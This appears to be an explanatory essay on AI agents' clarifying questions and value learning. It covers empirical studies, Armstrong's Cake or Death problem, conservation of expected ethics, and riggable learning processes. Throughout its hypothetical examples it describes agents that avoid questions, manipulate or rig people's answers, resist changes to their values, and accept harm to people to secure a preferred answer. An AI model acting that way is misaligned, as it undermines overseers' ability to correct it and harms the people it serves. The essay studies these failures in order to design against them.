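The training started from very detailed written descriptions of photographs. A language model split each description into separate details, hid between 1 and 15 of them, and turned the rest into an ordinary request for a picture. Qwen then questioned a simulated user who had the full description but answered only what Qwen asked. Afterward, Qwen wrote its own description, and its reward was the fraction of the hidden details it included. The training compared 32 attempts at the same request and reinforced those that recovered more details than average. A detail that Qwen could guess from the request alone would appear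 in most attempts, so the training mainly favored useful questions.

The untrained model recovered 27.7% of the hidden details when it could ask one question per detail, and the trained model recovered 78.2%. When they couldn't ask questions, they recovered 14.8% and 13.6% respectively. So training improved the model's questions and its use of the answers, but not its guesses.

The models did not learn as well when to stop asking. Training used a fixed number of questions, so nothing rewarded a good decision to stop. When the trained models could decide when to stop, they quit too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less.

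This is the only one of these studies in which real people answered an agent's questions during a task. In a preregistered experiment, 76 participants looked at a picture, wrote a request for it, and answered questions for as long as they liked before the system generated an image. They answered an average of 2.81 questions from the trained model and 4.90 from the untrained one, and the trained model's images came closer to the original. On the study's similarity scale, where a perfect match is 1, the exchange improved the image by 0.016 with the trained model and 0.0085 with the untrained one, so both improvements were small, though the trained model's was nearly twice as large.

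The trained model asked fewer questions, but the whole exchange averaged 267 words compared with 195, because its questions were about 21 words longer and people's replies about 17 words longer. People still finished sooner, in about 440 seconds rather than 534. An agent that measures burden only by the number of questions would miss the extra reading and writing. The experiment doesn't test the decision to ask, because both models asked a new question every turn until the person wanted to stop.

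### Several agents and one person

In all of these studies, each agent has a user to itself, but people increasingly run several agents at once. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) cites an internal Anthropic study that describes employees handling competing requests from their agents and building tools to sort them. It also describes customer-service agents at the booking company OpenTable, which follow rules on when to pass a case to a person. The company can adjust the thresholds when it is short of staff. In terms of the value of information, an answer then has to be worth more to justify taking up someone's attention.

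In the model that Wang and colleagues analyze, each agent lacks one piece of information. It can search old records, ask the person, or carry on with work that doesn't depend on the missing information. The person is only sometimes available and answers one question at a time. An agent can keep searching after it asks and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. The aim is to minimize the total burden of delays, searches, interruptions and answers.

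Wang and colleagues find that an agent with other work to do may need to ask sooner. Suppose there is an even chance that the missing fact is in the records, one search would show whether it is, and the person is available half the time. With the costs in one of their examples, an agent with nothing else to do should search first and ask only if that fails, so the person answers half the time. An agent with one more piece of work should ask at once, since the reply can arrive while it works, and search only if the person is away. The person then answers 75% of the time. Being able to withdraw a question can have a similar effect. In the same example, it raises the share of cases that the person answers from 50% to 75% and still lowers the total cost from 3.60 to 3.55. Wang and colleagues conclude that one shouldn't judge an agent by how rarely it asks.

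Another result is that an agent can't tell how important its question is from its own task alone. In one example, task A is urgent, but its missing fact is probably in the records. Task B is less urgent, and its fact is probably not there. If these are the only tasks, the person should answer A first. If there is also a task C that only she can resolve, she should answer B first while A's agent searches the records. That agent will probably find its fact, which leaves her free for C.

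Solving the full problem takes too long when there are many tasks, so Wang and colleagues propose a rule that estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, the rule's cost was on average within 0.07% of the best possible, and 18% to 31% lower than that of three simple rules, such as always asking about the most urgent task. They then had a recent OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, carry out purchasing tasks under the different rules. The model made no mistakes in 640 purchases, so any difference in cost came from the coordination. When the person was rarely available and searching had a high cost, the new rule reduced cost by 11% compared with a version that ignored the competition for the person's time, but the reduction varied so much over ten trials that they are weak evidence on their own.

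The model's agents never act on a best guess, and every answer they get is correct. A designer can use the model to decide whose question should go first, but not to decide whether an agent should ask at all, which is the choice REVOIR was built for.

### The answer exists before the question

Every test that scores an agent's result fixes what the user wants before the conversation begins. CondAmbigQA has a written meaning for each query, ADAPT has a list of preferences, and the image experiment has a photograph that participants could look at throughout. The scripted buyer in the purchasing tasks returns a stored requirement. These are mostly facts about a task, and even the kitchen preferences are far from a person's deeper values. M R and colleagues acknowledge that people often delegate work while their preferences are still uncertain or changing, and that their experiment doesn't cover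 this.

Because the target is fixed, an agent also can't gain by influencing the answer. If it talked the simulated user into the 1947 film when the record said 1994, it would lose marks. The same is true in the case of the owner who wanted dinner before the robot arrived. These experiments can therefore measure whether asking helps, but they would not reveal an agent that influences the answer when it can gain by doing so. Outside a test, there is usually no record of what the user wanted, only her approval of the result, and an agent that learns from her approval may gain by influencing it.

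Methods that forecast answers could favor a leading question by accident. Suppose REVOIR considers asking "You mean the 1947 film, right?" and its simulated user says yes whichever film she has in mind. Her yes is then no evidence of which film she means, so an agent that updated by Bayes' rule would keep its weight on the 1947 film at 0.6 and give the question no value. But REVOIR has a language model set the weights by rating how well each meaning fits the conversation. If the model treats the yes as evidence that she means the 1947 film, it will put nearly all the weight there, and the forecast score will rise from 0.6 to almost 1, making the leading question look as valuable as the honest one.

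Good's theorem does not apply here, because it assumes that the agent updates by Bayes' rule. The experiments by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues included users who dismissed questions, but none who agreed with whatever the question suggested.

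## Why would an agent avoid asking a question whose answer it can predict?

An agent that can predict the answer to a question may decide not to ask it because of what it predicts. Armstrong's Cake or Death problem shows how this can happen even when asking carries no penalty and the answer is honest. The name comes from a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard.

As in the first section, the agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths. It considers two utility functions equally likely to be right, u_cake, which gives 1 point per cake and ignores deaths, and u_death, which gives 1 point per death and ignores cakes. If the agent asks its programmer before it acts, her answer settles which function is right.

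If the agent doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, because at even odds between valuing cake and valuing death, three deaths have an expected value of 1.5 and one cake has an expected value of 0.5. The agent avoids asking only because death is the easier option to score well on.

### Judging future actions by present values

The decision rule from the first section uses P(C(u) | w), the probability of C(u) given everything that happens in the world w. In what Armstrong calls the naive form of the problem, the agent instead uses P(C(u) | e, a), the probability given only the evidence so far and the action under consideration. Armstrong notes that people often write the second in place of the first, and he finds the two mixed together in Dewey's 2011 paper.

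The agent doesn't know what the programmer will say, so given only that it will ask, each utility function is 50% likely to be correct. The altered rule uses that 50% in every world in which the agent asks, even the one in which it has just heard "cake". If it hears "cake", it will bake one cake, which it rates at 0.5. If it hears "death", it will cause three deaths, which it rates at 1.5. The two answers are equally likely, so asking is worth 1 on average. Not asking is worth 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask.

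The agent expects that hearing "death" would not change what it does, and that hearing "cake" would make it spend effort on a cake, which is a waste by its current values. An agent with this flaw will generally resist any change to its values, because it expects its future self to act on the new values but judges the results by the old ones.

The original rule scores each world by the values that are correct in that world. A cake baked after hearing "cake" is worth 1, and three deaths after hearing "death" are worth 3. Asking is worth 2 on average, so the agent asks, and would still ask if asking lowered the score by up to 0.5. Armstrong says the mistake is obvious in a small example like this but easy to make without realising it.

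### Knowing the answer without having heard it

The sophisticated form uses the corrected rule. Suppose the agent has worked out from earlier observations that the programmer will say "cake" if it asks. If it asks, it will bake one cake and score 1. If it doesn't ask, its probabilities will stay at 50-50, and it will cause three deaths and score 1.5. The agent therefore doesn't ask, because it scores higher that way.

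Armstrong compares avoiding the question to plausible deniability. The agent already knows what the programmer would say, but it updates its probabilities over values only when it hears an answer, not when it learns what the answer would be. *Cake, or death!* attributes the problem to a badly designed P(C(u) | w).

The same flaw can make an agent too eager to ask. Suppose it could make three cakes or cause one death, and still knew that the programmer would say "cake". Asking would be worth 3 and not asking would be worth 1.5, so the agent would give up as much as 1.5 points to hear an answer it could already predict. Armstrong expects such an agent to scheme to get someone to confirm "cake", and warns that the losses it accepts to do so could include serious harm to people.

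The agent doesn't have to be certain of the answer. If p is the probability that the programmer would say "cake", then in the original example asking is worth

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 3 = 3 − 2p

Not asking is worth 1.5 whatever p is, because the agent's forecast of the answer doesn't change its values. The agent therefore avoids the question whenever it is more than 75% confident the answer would be "cake".

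### Conservation of expected ethics

Armstrong's repair copies a property of ordinary Bayesian beliefs. Suppose an agent is about to observe either o or its opposite, ¬o, and this will affect how likely it considers a hypothesis h. The average of its two possible later probabilities, weighted by how likely each is, equals its present probability:

P(h | o) × P(o) + P(h | ¬o) × P(¬o) = P(h)

The agent can expect to change its mind, but not in a particular direction. If it knew that tomorrow's evidence would leave it 90% confident, it would be 90% confident today. Armstrong relates this to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle (1984), which is roughly that an agent should adopt its future probability estimates now if it knows what they will be.

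He proposes the same requirement for values and calls it "conservation of expected ethics". For every utility function u and every action a,

E(P(C(u) | a)) = P(C(u))

No action, including not asking, may change the expected probability that a utility function is correct. When both answers are equally likely, asking satisfies this condition, because the probability of u_cake will go to either 0 or 1 and its expected value stays at 0.5. When the agent knows that the answer would be "cake", asking takes the probability to 1 but not asking leaves it at 0.5, which violates the condition. To satisfy it, the agent has to treat u_cake as correct as soon as it knows what the programmer would say.

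The table compares the two kinds of agent in the original example. In the last column, the agent uses its forecast of the answer as its probability that cake is correct, then picks whichever option is worth more.

| Chance that she would say "cake" | Value of asking | Value of silence, if only a spoken answer counts | Value of silence, if the forecast counts too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
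| 25% | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 75% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 100% | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |

Asking is never worth less than the figure in the last column, as Good's theorem predicts. The agent that counts only spoken answers is too reluctant to ask in the lower rows and too eager in the upper ones. At 25%, it would give up a full point for information worth only 0.25.

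*Learning values versus indifference* points out that uncertainty about values can motivate an agent both to learn its values and to manipulate them. Here, an agent gains from learning when it moves from the last column to the "asking" column, and from manipulation if it can move up the "asking" column by making the programmer less likely to say "cake". Conservation of expected ethics keeps the gain from learning but removes the gain from manipulation, because influencing her answer no longer changes which values the agent expects to be correct.

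An agent that satisfies the condition may still decide not to ask. If it is certain that the programmer would say "cake", it would learn nothing from her answer, so it shouldn't take up her time. It will bake the cake without asking. Not asking is therefore not proof that an agent has the problem, and what it does next is better evidence.

The condition is easy to apply when there is only one programmer. One commenter on *Cake, or death!* suggests that an agent that doesn't ask should use the probabilities it would expect to have after asking. If there are several advisers who might disagree, it isn't obvious whose answer the agent should use. More generally, the commenter suggests that the agent keep a single distribution over utility functions and update it whenever its model of what the advisers will say changes.

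Designers can also use the condition to test agents that simulate answers. With REVOIR, for instance, a designer could detect a leading question by averaging the weights over all the simulated replies and comparing the average with the weights before the question. If they differ, the agent expects the question to push its probabilities in a particular direction.

### When the moral option is the hard one

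Some statements get around the condition by combining values and facts. Suppose the agent can make either three of one thing or one of another. It doesn't yet know which is easier to make, but it will find out before it acts. Its values are still 50-50, so it plans to make three of whichever is easier, which is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

Now suppose a reliable source tells the agent that the moral option is the hard one. Once the agent finds out which option is hard, it will make one of those and score 1. An agent that expects this statement can therefore keep its 1.5 by not listening. If it expected to hear that the moral option was the easy one, it would be very eager to ask, because it would then score 3.

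Conservation of expected ethics doesn't help, because the statement leaves cake and death each 50% likely to be correct. But it changes what the agent should believe once it knows which option is easy. The probability that cake is correct falls from 50% to 0 if cake is easy, and rises from 50% to 100% if cake is hard. These changes cancel out on average, so the condition is still satisfied.

Armstrong therefore strengthens the condition so that it holds given any fact h:

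E(P(C(u) | h, a)) = P(C(u) | h)

Let h be "cake is easy". If hearing the source would reduce the probability of u_cake to 0 when cake is easy, then that probability must already be 0 when cake is easy, even if the agent never listens. An agent that knows what the source would say will therefore make the hard option whether or not it listens, so listening and not listening are both worth 1.

The unconditional version has a worse failure. Armstrong (2016), in *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough*, imagines an agent that builds a robot to rewire people so that they answer at random or say the opposite of what they would have said. If the agent starts at 50-50, both plans satisfy the condition.

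With the original numbers, an agent might prefer a random answer to an honest one. Suppose the programmer has no settled view and would reply "I don't know". Asking her honestly leaves the agent at 50-50 between cake and death, with an expected score of 1.5. If the agent instead makes her say "cake" or "death" on the toss of a coin, and still takes her word as final, it will score 1 or 3 with equal probability. Its expected score rises by half a point to 2, even though the answer has nothing to do with what she thinks.

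The conditional version rules this out. Suppose somebody will toss the coin whether or not the agent builds the robot, and let h be "the coin lands heads", in which case the robot would make her say "cake". Given h, building the robot would raise the probability of u_cake from 50% to 100%, which the condition forbids. The condition also rules out the reversing robot, with h as "she was going to say cake".

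Philosophers had already studied the unconditional principle. Ryan Carey commented on Armstrong's 2016 post that it is roughly what Frank Arntzenius called "Weak Desire Reflection" in a 2008 paper on decision theory.

But requiring the condition for every fact would be a mistake. Suppose an open question always gets the programmer's true view and a leading question always gets the answer "cake". The agent should be certain that cake is correct if she says "cake" in reply to the open question, but stay at 50-50 if she says it in reply to the leading one. With h as "she says cake", the condition would make the agent's probability the same in both cases, so the agent couldn't discount answers to leading questions. It makes more sense to apply the condition only to facts that the agent's choice doesn't affect, such as which option is easy.

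Armstrong concedes that the condition may be too strong, and that designers may have to restrict the facts it covers. He also doesn't know how to build an agent that satisfies it. One idea is to start with rough initial probabilities and adjust them until the equalities hold, but he isn't sure this would work in general or handle extreme values.

Designers might also want an agent to actively try to learn its values, at least early on, instead of asking only when an answer would improve its decisions. Armstrong thinks this may be sensible, but it would bring back some of the original problem. Such an agent would have a reason to avoid anyone it expected to contradict the people it had already talked to, because the conversation would make it less certain of its values.

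### Would a true Bayesian have this problem?

Some readers of these posts doubted that a properly designed agent would behave like this. One commenter on *Cake, or death!* argued that an agent that has figured out that the programmer would say "cake" has enough evidence to conclude that it is in the world where cake is correct. The reply was that an agent that doesn't ask is in a third world, where nobody has said anything, and not in either of the worlds where she answers.

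The commenter then clarified that a possible world specifies what would happen under each strategy the agent could choose. On this definition, the programmer's answer is part of the world even if the agent never asks for it. If the agent knows that she would say "cake", then P(C(u_cake) | w) is 1 in every world it considers possible. Staying silent and causing three deaths would score 0, so the agent bakes the cake, which seems to resolve the puzzle.

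This removes the motive for avoiding the question, but an agent can still change what a person would say if asked. The comment thread *This should cause CIRL to have motivated and manipulative learning* makes this point about cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), an earlier name for the assistance game. Its example is a robot that could deliver something to a person's home or office, but would use more energy going to the office. If the robot's program counts home delivery as correct whenever the person would say "home" if asked, it will make the person say "home" if it can.

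A commenter on Armstrong's 2014 post *Proper value learning through indifference* raises another objection. A Bayesian doesn't avoid bad news, because avoiding it doesn't change the facts, just as skipping a medical test doesn't make anyone healthier. The commenter argues that an agent should have beliefs about what is really valuable, just as it does about anything else. If it believes that things are bad when people call them bad, and that people would probably call a particular thing bad, it should conclude that the thing is probably bad. The commenter thinks almost any practical system would make this inference and sees no reason to remove it.

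Armstrong's reply uses the example of a child who wants a cookie. The child gets its morality from its parents and is sure they would say that taking the cookie is wrong, so it takes the cookie without asking. Suppose the child assigns a utility of 0 to leaving the cookie, 1 to taking it without having heard that it is wrong, and −1 to taking it after hearing that. If it asks, it will hear "no", leave the cookie and score 0, whereas taking the cookie without asking scores 1. The child is maximising a consistent utility function in which asking makes the cookie less valuable, and it has made no mistake about the facts or the probabilities.

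Armstrong accepts that every non-naive value learner he has considered is equivalent to an agent with one fixed utility function. A comment on a post by Dewey, in *Value loading*, explains why. The part of the decision rule that adds up the candidate functions, Σ_u u(w) × P(C(u) | w), depends only on the world w, so it is a single utility function written in a complicated way. In the sophisticated form, that function gives 1.5 to a world with no question and three deaths, and 1 to a world where the programmer says "cake" and the agent bakes one, so asking makes things worse by this standard.

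The objectors are right that the agent isn't avoiding bad news about a fixed fact, but that doesn't make it safe. A perfectly rational agent can have a utility function that rewards it for not asking. Rationality alone therefore doesn't guarantee conservation of expected ethics, and designers have to give the agent values that satisfy it.

In the cookie example, many parents do think that taking a cookie after a refusal is worse than taking one without asking. Whether an act is acceptable can depend on what a person has said. For example, borrowing someone's car is fine if she has agreed to it. But in such cases the agent should treat the lack of an answer as a lack of permission. The agent in Cake or Death instead treats it as a reason to keep acting as if both answers were equally likely.

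### Which update rules have the problem?

The critic in the CIRL thread argues that, apart from the naive mistake, a designer can build an agent with this problem in only two ways. The designer can write the rule for updating on answers by hand, instead of modelling how people's values lead to what they say, or can make the person's values, as the agent models them, depend on what the agent does. An agent automatically satisfies conservation of expected ethics if it treats answers as evidence of values that were fixed before it first acted.

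The next table applies three definitions of "correct" to the sophisticated form, in which the agent knows that the programmer would say "cake". The last column assumes that the agent could get her to say "death" instead, without any penalty.

| What makes a utility function correct | Ask honestly | Stay silent | Get her to say "death" |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she has said | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| What she would say if asked | 1 | 1 | 3 |
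| What she wanted before the agent acted | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the bottom row, the agent knows she wanted cake all along, so it bakes a cake no matter what it gets her to say. Later work calls a learning process riggable if the agent can shift the expected result, as it can in the top two rows.

The critic thinks designers wouldn't use either of the faulty methods. The other side in the thread replies that most proposals for value learning violate the assumption of fixed values, probably including those that learn from people's approval. REVOIR also supports that reply, because relying on a language model's ratings is close to writing the update rule by hand.

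Designers may also have practical reasons for such a shortcut. A commenter on Armstrong's 2014 post points out that, while an AI is being developed, its programmers want it to accept corrections typed into an input field. Nobody can yet say formally what those corrections are evidence of. It is much easier to tell the AI to adopt whatever the field contains, but then the AI can gain by changing the contents.

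A wrong model of people causes a different problem. The critic says that an agent designed to assume people never misstate their values has no reason to manipulate anyone, because it believes that what people say always matches their fixed values and so can't be influenced. The reply is that the agent could still do similar harm. If someone at gunpoint says that she is maximally happy, an agent that assumes people are perfectly rational will conclude that people enjoy being threatened. Averaging the agent's forecasts wouldn't reveal the mistake, because its probabilities can satisfy conservation of expected ethics by its own calculations.

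The bottom row of the table therefore depends on a good response model. One commenter on the 2014 post doubts that an agent could reliably tell whether it had changed what a person wants or only what she says, because it would have to locate the effect of its action inside a model of her mind. Another replies that designers don't need a general definition of pressure, because they could describe one environment without pressure and have the agent work out what people would say there. The description would also have to specify the person as she was before the agent influenced her. Otherwise the agent could change her first and then predict what she would say, which would put it back in the middle row.

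## What must value learning satisfy so that asking cannot steer it?

The basic form of conservation of expected ethics still allows an agent to scramble or reverse people's answers. In 2020, Armstrong and colleagues defined a general version of this condition and a stricter one, and proved how the two are related. Their results apply to any rule that turns an agent's experience into a reward function, including a rule for interpreting answers to the agent's questions.

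### Learning processes

Armstrong and colleagues define a learning process as a rule that gives every candidate reward function a probability once the agent has finished interacting with the world:

P(R | h)

R is a reward function and h is a complete history. The definition covers careful Bayesian inference about what a person wants, but also a rule under which the agent writes "cake" or "death" on the ground and takes whatever it wrote as the truth. *Learning and manipulating learning* defends this broad use of "learning" by arguing that people generally count "ask your programmer" as learning, although an agent can manipulate it.

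The agent judges a policy π by the reward functions it would end up with:

V(π) = Σ_h P(h | π) × Σ_R P(R | h) × R(h)

This is the decision rule from the first section, except that histories replace worlds and the learning process gives the probability of each reward function.

### One rule in three households

Suppose a child can ask one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. Either parent would give a definite answer, and the child would treat it as final. Banking is the easier career to do well in, so the banker reward function gives 10 and the doctor reward function gives 1, whichever parent she asks.

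Whether she can steer this process depends on what she believes about her parents.

| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" if she asks her mother | Chance of "banker" if she asks her father | The learning process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her parents agree, and are equally likely to favor either career | 1/2 | 1/2 | uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | 1/2 | 1/2 | unriggable but influenceable |
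| Her mother would say "banker" and her father would say "doctor" | 1 | 0 | riggable |

In the bottom row, the child chooses her career by choosing whom to ask. Asking her mother is worth 10 and asking her father is worth 1, so she asks her mother. She already knew what each parent would say, so she learns nothing from the answer.

To define "riggable" exactly, Armstrong and colleagues use the average reward function after a history, in which each candidate counts in proportion to its probability:

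e(h) = Σ_R P(R | h) × R

A learning process is unriggable if the expected value of this average,

Σ_h P(h | π) × e(h)

is the same for every policy π. It has to be the same when the agent starts and also from any later point in its history. Otherwise the process is riggable. In the top two rows, the result is half the banker function plus half the doctor function, whichever parent the child asks. In the bottom row, it is the banker function if she asks her mother and the doctor function if she asks her father.

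An agent with an unriggable learning process can still decide how much to learn. If the tossed coin from the first section determined its reward function, the agent could choose whether to look at the coin but could not turn it over.

A learning process is uninfluenceable if the agent learns its reward function only by learning facts about its environment:

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

Here μ is an environment, a full description of how the world would respond to anything the agent might do. P(R | μ) specifies which reward function is correct in that environment, and P(μ | h) is the agent's belief, after the history h, that it is in μ. The agent's actions affect what it learns about the environment, but not which reward function is correct there. An earlier post, *uninfluenceable agents*, bases its definition on the similar idea that all uncertainty about the correct reward function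 comes from uncertainty about the initial state of the world.

The top row fits this formula. Either both parents would say "banker" and the banker function is correct, or both would say "doctor" and the doctor function is correct. The child can find out which is true by asking either parent.

The middle row does not fit it. In one possible world, the child's mother would say "banker" and her father would say "doctor". If the child hears "banker" from her mother, she becomes certain that banking is correct, although she still thinks this world is as likely as the one where both parents would say "banker". She can be certain only if banking is correct in both worlds. But if she hears "doctor" from her father, the same reasoning requires medicine to be correct in the world where her parents disagree. No fixed fact about that world can satisfy both requirements, so what is correct there depends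 on whom she asks.

Ryan Carey, in a comment on *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (Armstrong, 2020), suggests an analogy with medical trials. A drug that helps some patients and harms others equally has no effect on average. Unriggability corresponds to having no average effect, and uninfluenceability to having no effect on any patient. In the middle row, the choice of parent makes no difference in the two worlds where the parents agree. In one of the other two, asking the mother instead of the father changes the answer to "banker", and in the other it changes the answer to "doctor", so the effects cancel out.

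### A careful rule can be riggable

It is hard to tell by looking at a learning rule whether an agent can rig it. *Learning and manipulating learning* describes an AI that must ask one of two guards whether people prefer cake or death, when one of the guards always lies. Under one rule, the AI immediately asks a guard at random and takes the answer as the truth. Under another, it first makes sure which guard is honest, then accepts only his answer.

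The second rule is riggable, although it seems better. Suppose the AI is almost sure that the red guard is honest and would say "cake", and death is much easier to maximise. The rule doesn't change the AI's probabilities until the AI is sure, so the AI can avoid accepting "cake" by stopping its investigation just before that point. It could also take its time and force the honest guard to say "death".

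Under the first rule, the AI can't do this, because it has no choice about whom to ask or when. It still learns that either this guard is honest and people prefer cake, or he is a liar and they prefer death. But it adopts the wrong reward function whenever it happens to ask the liar. So a process that the AI can't steer can still be a poor way to find out what people want.

### Reversing what the agent learns

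An agent with an unriggable learning process can't make one reward function more likely on average, but it may be able to choose the circumstances in which it gets each one. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, an agent is about to play chess, and a coin toss decides its side. On heads, it plays white and gets a reward of 1 if white wins. On tails, it plays black and gets a reward of 1 if white doesn't win. Before the toss, the agent may take an action that swaps the two reward functions but not the sides. If it does this and then plays white, it is rewarded if white doesn't win.

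The coin is fair, so each reward function has a probability of one half whether or not the agent swaps them. This makes the process unriggable. The agent will still swap them, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one. If the agent would win half the games it tried to win, swapping roughly doubles its expected reward.

The swap helps because the coin determines both the goal and how easy that goal is to achieve. The child in the middle row would gain nothing by reversing the answers, because banking gives 10 and medicine gives 1 in every world, and the reversal doesn't change how likely each career is. An agent whose principal tends to want whatever is hardest for the agent would be in the same position as the chess player, and would gain by getting her to say the opposite of what she means.

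The conditional form of conservation of expected ethics, from the last section, does rule out the swap, because given that the coin lands heads, swapping changes the probability that white should win from 1 to 0. Uninfluenceability also rules it out, as long as the agent believes its choice doesn't affect how the coin lands.

### When the two conditions are equivalent

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The agent's policy affects which evidence it sees, but the average of its possible later beliefs about the environment always equals its current belief. So if the correct reward function depends only on the environment, the average reward function can't depend on the policy.

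The converse is true only if we can change the description of the world. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart, possibly with a larger set of environments, that gives every observation the same probability and leads to the same average reward function after every complete history.

The original four worlds are enough for the child whose parents answer independently if the reward functions change. In one version, the correct function is double the banker function where both parents would say "banker", double the doctor function where both would say "doctor", and zero where they would disagree. If her mother says "banker", there is an even chance that her father would have agreed, so her expected reward function is half of double the banker function, which is the banker function, as before.

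In a variation, both parents write down their answers, the child chooses whose answer will count, and then she sees both. This method no longer works because she then knows exactly which world she is in. Armstrong and colleagues have to add twelve impossible worlds to the original four, in which her choice of parent changes what the parents have already written.

*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, a 2021 post, gives a less mathematical explanation. Suppose a ghost has already decided which career the child should take, and will possess whichever parent she asks and give that answer. The child can't tell this apart from having two independent parents, because each answer is equally likely whichever parent she asks. But now there is a fixed fact for her to learn, which is what the ghost wants.

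The same redescription works for the chess example. Suppose there is a fixed fact about whether white should win, and the coin is rigged so that its result depends on the agent's choice. If white should win, the coin lands heads when the agent leaves the reward functions alone and tails when it swaps them. If white shouldn't win, it does the opposite. The agent would still see heads half the time whatever it did, and each result would give it the same reward function as with a fair coin. In this description the process is uninfluenceable, and swapping changes which side the agent plays instead of what it is rewarded for.

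The agent would still swap and lose on purpose. The theorem preserves the average reward functions, so it also preserves the best policy, even if nobody wanted that policy. A proof that a process is uninfluenceable is therefore reassuring only if the environments in it are realistic. A designer has to check that the agent doesn't believe in coins that react to its plans, or in parents whose written answers change when it chooses between them.

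The ghost and the independent parents do differ when the child can learn more. According to *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, a process that is unriggable but influenceable is unstable. The child's process is unriggable only while she thinks "mother says banker, father says doctor" is exactly as likely as the reverse. If she learns from her mother's diary that her mother would say "doctor", asking her mother is worth 1, but asking her father is still worth 5.5, the average of 10 and 1, so she will avoid her mother. If she finds the ghost's diary instead, she learns as much about her father's answer as about her mother's, and has no reason to prefer asking either.

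A process that allows her to find her mother's diary was never unriggable, because the definition has to hold at every point in the history. An agent that talks to people and reads their messages will keep finding out how each of them is likely to answer, so a designer who has checked that the probabilities balance at the start can't rely on them to stay balanced. They will stay balanced if the answers have a common cause, such as parents who have already agreed.

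### Accepting a certain loss

A riggable process can lead an agent to choose an option that is worse under every reward function it is considering. In the earlier example of the child whose mother would say "banker" and whose father would say "doctor", suppose that asking the mother now carries a penalty of 1 under both reward functions.

| | If banking is correct | If medicine is correct |
|---|---|---|
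| She asks her mother | 9 | 0 |
| She asks her father | 10 | 1 |

Asking her father earns 1 point more than asking her mother in both columns. But asking her mother makes banking correct and earns her 9 points, while asking her father makes medicine correct and earns her 1. She therefore asks her mother, giving up the extra point that asking her father would earn under either reward function.

Rohin Shah gives an example about asking in a comment on *Why we want unbiased learning processes*. Suppose designers want an agent to ask before it acts, so they make asking score higher than acting under every possible reward function. The agent is deciding whether to give a person heroin or ask her first. If it gives her the drug, it will see her look of ecstasy and conclude that giving heroin is worth 5 and asking is worth 7. If it asks, she will say no, and it will conclude that giving heroin is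 worth −1 and asking is worth 1. Asking is worth 2 more under either conclusion, but the agent compares the 5 it would get by giving her heroin with the 1 it would get by asking, so it gives her the heroin without asking.

Shah thinks it is wrong that the agent knows how each action would make it update. Designers can't fix this by slightly raising the reward for asking. A bonus that is the same under every reward function must outweigh everything the agent gains by ending up with the function that gives higher rewards. In Shah's example, the bonus would have to be more than 4 points.

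Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never accepts a loss that is certain under every candidate reward function. The agent's actions can't change the average reward function, so it can't offset such a loss by shifting toward a candidate that gives higher rewards.

They also prove a converse. If a process is riggable, some relabelling of its reward functions would make the agent accept a sure loss. A relabelling keeps the learning rule but changes what each reward function rewards. For the child whose parents are known to disagree, suppose "banker" now selects a function that gives 1 for asking her mother and 2 for asking her father, and "doctor" selects one that gives −1 and 0. Asking her mother leads to "banker" and a reward of 1, while asking her father leads to "doctor" and a reward of 0. She therefore asks her mother, although asking her father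 is better by 1 under both functions. The proof applies the same construction to any two actions that lead to different average reward functions.

The theorem doesn't imply that every riggable agent behaves this badly. Without the penalty, the child isn't certain to lose anything by asking her mother. But a designer who finds that a riggable process works well with one set of rewards has no guarantee that it will work well with another.

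Unriggability has other benefits. *Reward function learning: the learning process* states that an agent with an unriggable learning process is indifferent to rewards it has already collected. The robot with the levers in the first section does care about them, because it can push a lever to make its past work count. The post also notes that an agent with an unriggable process can use Q-learning, a standard method in which a system learns by trial and error how much total reward to expect after each action in each situation.

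### The gridworld

Armstrong and colleagues tested the parent example in a simulated grid four squares wide and three high. The agent starts in the middle row, with the father one square to its west and the mother two squares to its east. Money lies one square to its north, and a stethoscope one square to its south. Reaching the money gives 10 under the banker reward function, and reaching the stethoscope gives 1 under the doctor function. Both functions subtract 0.1 every turn. An episode ends when the agent reaches either object or walks into a wall.

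The agent asks a parent by entering that parent's square, and the first answer it gets determines its reward function. If it never asks, it continues to give each career equal probability. Armstrong and colleagues compared this "standard" agent with an uninfluenceable one, for which the correct career is whatever the mother would say if the agent went straight to her. They used the mother's answer as the true standard for both agents.

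Each agent had 36 possible states, one for each combination of the twelve squares and three beliefs (banker, doctor or undecided). Armstrong and colleagues trained the agents with Q-learning, with 1000 runs for each setup. The agents took a random exploratory action a tenth of the time, and an episode lasted at most ten turns. The table gives the value of each agent's best policy, measured first by the agent's own learning process and then by the mother's answer.

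| Parents' answers | Agent | What it does | Value by its own process | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Standard | asks mother, then takes money | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| | Uninfluenceable | takes money | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Standard | takes money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 |
| | Uninfluenceable | takes stethoscope | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Independent | Standard | asks father, then obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 |
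| | Uninfluenceable | asks mother, then obeys | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Always the same | Both | asks father, then obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent asks a pointless question. The mother always says "banker", but the agent's learning process counts her answer only after the agent has heard it. The agent therefore takes five turns to visit her and come back for the money, which it could have reached in one. This is another certain loss, since going straight to the money would score 0.4 more under the banker function and incur a smaller time penalty under the doctor function.

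The second case resembles the sophisticated form of Cake or Death. Both parents would say "doctor". If the agent asks the father, its best remaining option is the stethoscope, which yields 0.7 after three turns. If it asks nobody, it stays at even odds, and the money has an expected value of 4.9 (half of 10, minus 0.1 for the turn). So it takes the money, which is worth nothing by either parent's standard.

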